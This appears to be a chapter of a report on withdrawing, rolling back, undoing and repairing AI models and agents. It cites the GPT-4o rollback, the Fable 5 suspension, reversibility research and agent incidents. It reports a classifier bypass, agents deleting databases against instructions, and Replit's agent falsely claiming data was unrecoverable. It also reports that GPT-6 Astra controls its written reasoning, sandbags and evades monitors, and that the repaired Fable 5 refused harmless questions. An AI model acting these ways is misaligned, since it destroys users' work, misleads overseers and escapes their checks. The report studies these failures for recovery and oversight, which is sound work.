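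Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. They felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

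A larger trial would probably not have changed the outcome. OpenAI judged its trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure, and ten times as many users would only have made the favourable result look more certain. The rule of three does not help here either, because the fault was not rare and the ratings made it look like success.

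The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

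The failure lasted about five days, with a partial remedy after about three and a half. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI went back to the earlier version before it had fully explained the fault, which was sensible because that version was known to work. Its account on 2 May was still an early assessment.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was an impression and the trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an earlier trial with volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers are a poor sample for comparing error rates, but they may describe problems that ratings miss. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed a difference had no announcement to connect it with, which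 may have made the fault harder to report.

### When users do not want the model withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o that people had used for less than a week with one they already knew. In August, it tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days.

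By then GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty two years earlier. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models once other products relied on them. They noted that Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made up facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

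Users' dependence on GPT-4o was partly emotional. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance among the concerns that sycophancy raises, and had noted that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Withdrawing a model is awkward when its fault is that it makes people rely on it too much, because the people it has harmed most may object most strongly to losing it.

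The August withdrawal shows how much pressure a company can expect when it withdraws a model. But OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as an emergency, so the case doesn't show that users could have forced it to restore a model it considered dangerous. A gradual withdrawal with a date announced in advance would reduce the shock, but a company can't do that when it has to withdraw a model immediately.

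### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw a model on the same day in June 2026 because of a decision made outside the company. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting security holes in software, so only trusted partners received it. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers check its conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

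Amazon researchers bypassed these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several security holes and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

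O'Brien and colleagues would class the order as a restriction on users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Developers have to build the means for a milder response in advance, just as they do for an off-switch.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic argued that one narrow way around the safeguards should not lead to recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

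Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could find the same security holes, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, suspending Fable 5 removed little that an attacker could not get from other models. But this evidence comes from the company whose product was suspended, and its account does not explain the government's reasons in as much detail.

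Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its suspension. Access through other companies' cloud services soon followed, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

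Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier used in the repair flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes complaints that the restored model refused basic questions in biology. Anthropic had already set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and the repair made the filters stricter.

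Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. But customers can come to depend on a model that quickly if their software switches to a supplier's newest model automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies using Fable 5 in their own systems might face interruptions, even if all their staff were American. It advised them to find every tool that called the model and consider redirecting or disabling it. These companies could redirect their tools to Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models, which remained available. They would have been worse off if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

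### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer cannot switch off these copies. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and users can alter the model or remove its safeguards.

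O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The same applies to stolen or leaked weights. Developers have only partial control over copies held by partner companies, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require these partners to carry out any correction.

Cloud companies could help stop some dangerous models, because large models need a lot of computing power and most large-scale services run in data centres that belong to a few providers. A provider could help identify who is running a dangerous model and cut off their service. This would not stop someone with enough hardware of their own, and it becomes less useful as models of a given ability get smaller.

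Publishing a model's weights also makes developers less likely to correct other models. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw a model if they expect open-weight models to match it soon.

Open weights do help people who want to return to an earlier version. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can keep that exact version for as long as it likes, and no supplier can replace it with one that behaves differently. ChatGPT's users could not keep the earlier version in April or August 2025. However, the developer of an open-weight model loses control over every downloaded copy. That may be a good trade-off for ordinary faults, but it is a bad one for a capability that a few people could use to do great harm, because a single remaining copy may be enough.

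### Keeping withdrawal possible

Carlucci and colleagues studied AI coding agents that work inside the company that develops them, using a safety engineering method that starts from dangerous states and derives rules to prevent them. One such state is a deployment whose dependencies prevent people from safely rolling the system back or shutting it down. The resulting design requirement is that a deployment must not create such dependencies at any point in its operation.

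In the refund example, the shop breaks this rule when it connects the warehouse to the assistant so that no parcel can leave without the assistant's approval. Staff can still switch the assistant off, but doing so stops the business, so they will hesitate. The shop could avoid this by letting the warehouse also accept approvals from an older version of the assistant or from a clerk.

Carlucci and colleagues add two rules in case the first one fails. If people discover that they can no longer roll back or shut down safely, they must restore that ability before the AI takes any further action that affects safety. If this loss has already caused harm, they must stop or isolate the AI by other means, such as ending its programs from outside, disconnecting it from the network or cancelling its credentials. They must remove the dependency before using the system again.

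The first rule is strict, and a company can follow it more easily in its own code than in a public service. OpenAI could not prevent people from becoming attached to GPT-4o, and no supplier sees everything its customers build. A supplier can still keep an earlier version running, require fallbacks in its contracts and practise a withdrawal before it needs one. The second rule is the hardest to apply, because people may have to hold back a system just after finding that they cannot safely stop it. They would need a separate way to block its actions, built before the system went into use.

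## Undoing what an AI agent has done

Stopping an agent or restoring an older model doesn't recover money the agent has paid out or files it has deleted. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. The context is everything the model reads before choosing its next action, such as its instructions, earlier results and notes. People can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only data, but the outside world is harder to restore. If a shop deletes the last ten minutes of its refund assistant's context, the assistant has no record of a refund it paid during that time, but the customer still has the money.

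Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, which count an action as irreversible if nobody can undo or offset it at an acceptable cost. Their practical advice is still useful. A more capable model can't unsend an email, so developers should instead add tools for reversing actions, such as a way to cancel an order, or have the agent leave irreversible steps until last.

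They also try to predict how often an agent will take actions that nobody can exactly reverse. If a quarter of its tools have such effects, they expect at least 25 such actions in 100 steps. This is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An assistant that looks up 99 orders and sends one email has taken one such action in 100 steps, even if a quarter of its tools have effects that can't be exactly reversed.

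People also have to decide how far back to go. Suppose an agent organising a party has read the guests' calendars, drafted a guest list, booked a hall for Friday and ordered flowers. Its user then moves the party to Saturday. Zhai and colleagues' rule is to return to the point just before the earliest action that has lasting effects and no longer fits, which here is the hall booking. The agent keeps the calendars and the guest list, cancels the hall and plans the rest again. In tests with a real language model and simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting again and discarded roughly a fifteenth as many steps. But the rule undoes everything after the first conflict, so the agent would also cancel the flowers, even if the florist could deliver them on either day.

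### Five classes of reversibility

If an organisation knows which of an agent's actions people can undo, it can decide in advance which ones the agent may take alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action for this purpose. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the online shop.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
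|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Looking up an order | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Editing an internal guide that keeps every earlier version | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ordering stock that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
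| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to the customer database | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing one customer's address to another | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, the R1 case, has three conditions. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever restores it must already have permission to write that state back without needing anyone else. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose the assistant sets the price of a kettle to $4 instead of $40. The shop's log still has the old price, so the first condition is met. But the assistant may not have permission to raise prices, and a customer may already have bought the kettle for $4.

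An action's class describes how well people can recover from it, not how much harm it does. Cancelling an order may be fully compensable and still leave a customer without medicine for a week.

One tool can belong to several classes, depending on how the agent uses it. A SELECT command in a database usually only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore gives each tool the class of its broadest effect unless a narrow rule covers the request, and it treats unknown tools as R4.

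Saving a copy first can change an action's class. Overwriting a file is R4 if no other copy exists, but R1 if the system has confirmed a backup and nobody outside has seen the change. If the backup fails, the action is R4 again and the agent has to ask.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs without saving and then reopened them. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an editor with formatting. The browsers also differed in their settings and in how the researchers controlled them, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a single label for every "close tab" action will be wrong for some users.

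### How far the labels agree with other judgements

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 of the tools in R0 and 115 in R4. They made the labels with help from AI and present them as drafts, so the figures do not measure how often agents do irreversible things.

MCP already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and found that the result differed from their label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 tools, the difference would decide whether an agent has to ask for approval. Approval would be required for 41 of these only under the hints, and for the other 20 only under the labels. Those 20 include 14 tools labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts too, so this does not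 show which are right. However, the hints can't express compensation, so they did not match the labels for any of the 13 R2 tools compared.

Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of them (about 51 per cent), were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The check was not independent, because he is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The paper therefore does not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

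The sample included all 31 tools with the draft label "restorable", but Sufi gave that label to only two tools in the sample. Some of the disagreements came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. Neither can be determined from a tool's description, because both depend on where an organisation uses the tool and what permissions the agent has.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two sets of test tasks. In some runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. A simple rule requiring approval for every action except reads would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. Their guard would have paused all 29.

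The guard caught the other 11 because of how it classifies web requests. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats a visit to a website that is not on an approved list as R4, since the agent could send the data out in the request. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads instead, the number fell back to 18, so the improvement came from this rule and not from the five classes in general.

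The guard did not reduce interruptions either. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. The runs were recordings, so they show where the guard would have paused but not whether anyone would have refused the action.

### When restoring a copy erases someone else's work

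Suppose an AI agent wrongly edits one paragraph of a shop's returns guide, and an employee later corrects a different paragraph. If someone then undoes the agent's mistake by restoring the copy saved before it, they also erase the employee's correction, and the employee may not find out.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to restore a file in this situation, using four small text files.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
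|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone for a person to fix | Leaves the file alone for a person to fix |
| Merge, removing only the agent's changes | Removes the mistake and keeps the later work | Leaves the file alone for a person to fix |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify who changed what. It can't resolve cases where the agent and a colleague both edited the same line, because the colleague may have built on the agent's wording.

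An undo command can also undo the wrong change. Git, a system programmers often use, stores each set of changes as a commit. The documented way to undo the agent's commit was to move the branch back by one commit. When another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

In another test, an agent created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, but also deleted the new row. A check that only compares the database with its original state would count this as a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want to check after every restoration both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. In their tests, the edits came one after another, so they did not learn what happens if somebody changes the data during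 a restoration.

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work has to be preserved when undoing it. A shop that notices a bad edit within a minute can usually restore the whole file, but after a month it may have to go through the changes one at a time.

### Sagas and planned compensation

When people cannot restore the earlier state, they may still be able to compensate for the change. In 1987, database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method for doing this called a saga. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step an offsetting action in advance. If a step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

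An AI agent should take irreversible steps last. Suppose an agent booking a business trip reserves a hotel room, which it can cancel for free, and then a flight, which it can cancel for $40. It then tries to buy a non-refundable train ticket, but the train is full. The agent cancels the flight and then the room, and the traveller loses $40. If it had bought the train ticket first and then found that the flight was full, the traveller would have lost the price of the ticket.

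Compensating for an action, for example by cancelling a hotel booking, leaves traces that exact restoration would not. The hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the airline's website is down, and somebody then has to notice the failure and finish the job by hand.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, in which a language model, while planning a task, also writes the actions that would offset each step. This saves programmers from writing them all, but a model that misunderstands a step may also write the wrong action to offset it.

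POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. People first write down which actions can undo or offset which others, and how completely. The software then searches these rules for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one. It scores each step between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the sequence scores below 0.8, or no sequence exists, POLAR blocks the action.

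Blocking everything that people can't easily undo can stop an agent from doing its job. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the score of the model that had been best at the shop's tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented, so the tests can't show whether a lower score is worth accepting.

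### GuardedAct's formula

A reversible action can still do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, therefore combine reversibility with blast radius in a system called GuardedAct. It is for online services made of many connected programs. When one program fails, a language model suggests repairs, such as restarting it. GuardedAct tries each repair on a simulated copy of the service and estimates how much of the traffic would suffer as a result. It then calculates a "rollback confidence":

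RC = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the estimated blast radius of the repair, and *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the same incident. *r*, which is between 0 and 1, describes how easily people can undo that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set *r* using 30 past recoveries they had labelled by hand. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

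A configuration rollback with half the maximum blast radius has an RC of 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.95, and it runs automatically. A restart with the same blast radius has an RC of 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55, and it goes to a person. The table lists the results for all five types of repair.

| Repair | *r* | RC at half of *B*max | RC at *B*max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
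| Limit the rate of incoming requests | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Drain work from a program | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

As the last column shows, a configuration rollback can never score below 0.9, so it always passes, even if the simulation predicts that it will disrupt every program in the service. This is a problem because returning to an earlier version can be harmful, as Knight Capital found when it spread its fault to more servers. Even if people can easily reverse a bad rollback, customers suffer until they do.

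A repair's score also depends on the other repairs the model generates, because the formula compares its blast radius with the largest in the set. Suppose the model generates only a restart, with a blast radius of 2. Since 2 is also the maximum, the restart scores 0.1 and goes to a person. Now suppose the model also generates a plan to shift all traffic, with a blast radius of 10. The restart's share of the maximum falls to 0.2 and its score rises to 0.82, so it runs automatically even though it is no safer than before.

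GuardedAct would solve both problems if it sent a person every repair whose blast radius exceeded a fixed limit, no matter how reversible the repair was. POLAR's weakest-step rule is similar, because a good score for one step cannot make up for a bad score for another.

GuardedAct nonetheless did well in tests by its developers, who caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network, 100 times each. When a language model carried out its own repairs without checks, the service recovered in 64 per cent of trials, and the repairs harmed 25.6 per cent of the programs that had been working. With GuardedAct, the figures were 87.4 per cent and 5.2 per cent. GuardedAct also reversed 90 per cent of failed repairs, compared with 55 per cent without checks.

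GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of the repairs to a person, yet the average recovery took only 61 seconds. Real operators would probably need longer just to read the request. The tests also assumed that an earlier diagnosis had found the right program. Cai and colleagues warn that a repair aimed at the wrong program could look harmless in the simulation and run automatically.

### Replit, AWS and PocketOS

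Three incidents show how much recovery depends on preparation that the agent cannot undo. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts one from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the live application's database and then told him that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back.

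The recovery worked because Replit had saved checkpoints of the project. A Replit spokesperson confirmed this in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* and said the agent had made up its claim that restoring was impossible. Replit has since made the agent search its documentation before answering such questions. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that could be recovered.

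Vanlightly thinks an agent may be a poor judge of its own mistakes because the error that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. His other example, from the same month, is a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved each file to a place that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the folder it had never created. This account comes from a single user's post, which has since been deleted. Vanlightly recommends recovery tools that do not depend on the agent, such as logs, versioned data and backups that the agent can read but not change.

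The AWS case, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly caused a thirteen-hour outage, is more disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

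Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It says a user had misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the interruption as brief. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

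Both accounts describe a missing safeguard, though they disagree about the cause. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Colleagues would have faced the same repair if an engineer had deleted the environment by hand. Amazon did not explain in its statement how staff restored the service. If Kiro did delete the environment, they presumably rebuilt it from its saved settings, which is possible as long as the customers' billing data is stored elsewhere.

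PocketOS, an American company that supplies software to car rental firms, was less well prepared. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds during a routine task, according to ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*. The agent's later apology included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". Such an explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model writes it afterwards and can make it up, as Replit's agent did.

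| | Replit | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was lost | A production database | Reportedly, the environment behind one service | A production database and its backups |
| Who or what was affected | One user's application | A cost-reporting service in one region | The company's whole database |
| What recovery depended on | Checkpoints that survived the deletion | Probably settings and data stored elsewhere | Any copies that the agent could not reach |

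The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice, diagnose and stop it, so the company's preparation mattered more than the speed of its staff. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them too. ITPro's article recommends checking whether live systems and backups share passwords or administrators. The article comes from an employee of Commvault, which sells backup products, but the advice follows from the facts of the case. The article does not mention whether PocketOS got its data back.

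Before an agent's actions take effect, organisations can also make them easier to undo. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, worked on an agent that updates job records for a cleaning company. The agent sometimes risked replacing a good record with a bad one, which could affect what people were paid. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store, so that an employee can undo a mistake if this second agent detects signs of overwriting. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC would rather leave critical changes to an ordinary script, which always follows the same steps. The script can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact steps needed to return to it.

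An AI agent's actions are easiest to undo inside an organisation's own systems. The software company Rubrik sells a tool that reverses agents' changes to files and databases. But its head of AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions beyond a company's control are harder to undo.

### How much research covers recovery

Researchers have paid far more attention to what agents remember than to how people can undo the effects of those memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it took.

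Even 27 may overstate the number of systems that would help after a serious mistake. The count includes systems that correct a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found the last kind to be the rarest. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, but they aimed most of their searches at rollback and related subjects, so they are unlikely to have found so little simply because they weren't looking for it.

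Before anything goes wrong, an agent has to record the stored information behind each of its actions. If a faulty refund assistant leaves false notes in customers' records, staff can prevent further wrong refunds by deleting the notes, but they still don't know which past refunds to reclaim. If each payment lists the notes the assistant relied on, staff can find the wrong refunds at once. Otherwise they have to check every refund made since the assistant wrote the notes.

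### AgentRewind's recovery results

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months after the survey, provides some of the missing measurements for agents working on files. Its system saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder as a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and the files together, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue.

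Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row. They continued each run in two copies and let the agent rewind in only one of them. In both copies, the agent received the same message asking for a different approach. It recovered in 15 of the 50 runs (30 per cent) with rewinding and in 4 (8 per cent) without it. Even with rewinding, the agent did not recover in the other 35 runs.

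Rewinding helped more when it was available from the start. On a set of 82 long engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built themselves, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time without AgentRewind and 87.8 per cent with it. The improvement was smaller on an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

They also removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered.

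| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the agent's context was worse than not rewinding. The agent lost its record of what it had done, but the damaged files remained, so it misunderstood the state of its surroundings. Rewinding without keeping a note was also worse than not rewinding, perhaps because the agent could repeat the same mistake.

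One task shows why going back part of the way can be better than starting again. The agent, using a smaller version of the model, had to repair some astronomy software and then list a set of image files. Six of the files had been damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the software but chose a wrong setting for the listing program, and the program overwrote the six files with valid ones. When the agent carried on from there, it made new damaged files that did not match the originals. When it started again each time, it got the original files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the listing, kept the repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

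After each attempt in these tests, an automatic checker reported the first requirement the agent had not met. Many agents in ordinary use get no such feedback. An agent that pays wrong refunds, for example, would have no reason to rewind. Zhuang and colleagues list this dependence on outside checks among AgentRewind's limits.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder. It can't reverse a message, a payment or any other effect on an outside service, and rewinding can make such effects worse. Suppose an agent refunds a customer, gets stuck on the next step and returns to a checkpoint from before the refund. Its context no longer contains the refund, so it may pay the customer again unless its note mentions the refund. Waghmare and Sufi describe another system, ACRFence, that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what an agent may repeat after a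 rewind.

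## Inspecting and repairing a model

Rewinding an agent undoes one mistake, but an agent with a faulty model will probably make the same kind of mistake again. To prevent that, people have to repair the model, which is harder than fixing ordinary software. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the place where their program looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, correct it, and run the same file again to check that the program no longer crashed. A language model has no single place to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts together. A change that stops the model from flattering people in a test may not stop it in other conversations, or may damage something unrelated.

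People can still trace some faults to their origin in training. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins so often. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the creatures appeared especially often in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from training that contained these words with answers that did not. It found that one of the signals used to score answers had favored those that mentioned goblins over otherwise similar answers. The search was fairly easy because OpenAI could look for specific words.

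### What people can inspect

Most faults can't be found by searching for a keyword, so people have to combine several kinds of evidence. The most direct is the model's inputs and outputs. If a shop replays a customer's message and gets the same wrong refund, its staff have a repeatable fault to investigate. But a small change in wording can change the answer a lot, so good behaviour on a set of test prompts is only weak evidence of how the model will behave on others.

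*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two examples. Google's Gemma 3 writes distressed-sounding replies, but only after several turns of conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. Researchers had to search on a large scale to find prompts that trigger these claims.

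Logs record which version of the model was running, what it read and which tools it used. Developers also keep checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find roughly when a fault appeared, then look at what the model was training on at the time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting faulty models, recommends such checks. Timing alone doesn't prove the cause, because many things change between two checkpoints.

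The training data may contain the cause of a failure, but people need some idea of what to look for before they can search it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tracing a model's behaviour to its training data as an unsolved problem.

### Astra's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps and may catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. However, the steps are also text that the model generates, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

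When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that this evidence had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a trade publication, gives the control scores as 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. A higher score is worse for monitoring, because a model that can control its reasoning can leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

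OpenAI's system card, its technical report on the model, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack. The post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card as reporting a decrease on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it pushed the model to evade monitoring. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

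OpenAI also stresses that Astra generally behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison is hard to interpret if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, because a model whose reasoning reveals less would also receive fewer flags.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that repeats part of the model's internal computation, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded from its own results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

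### Turning activations into sentences

Another way to inspect a model is to look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, on the theory that a description must contain real information if the second copy can recover the numbers from it.

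Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the match like this:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped them find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, and still did when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original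 language.

The descriptions can be wrong, because the training rewards good reconstruction rather than truth. One description mentioned a white jacket that was not in the text. People can easily check a claim about the text, but a claim about reasoning that the model never wrote down is hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other methods. Generating the descriptions also takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring, since each activation requires hundreds of words or word fragments.

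### The search for a planted objective

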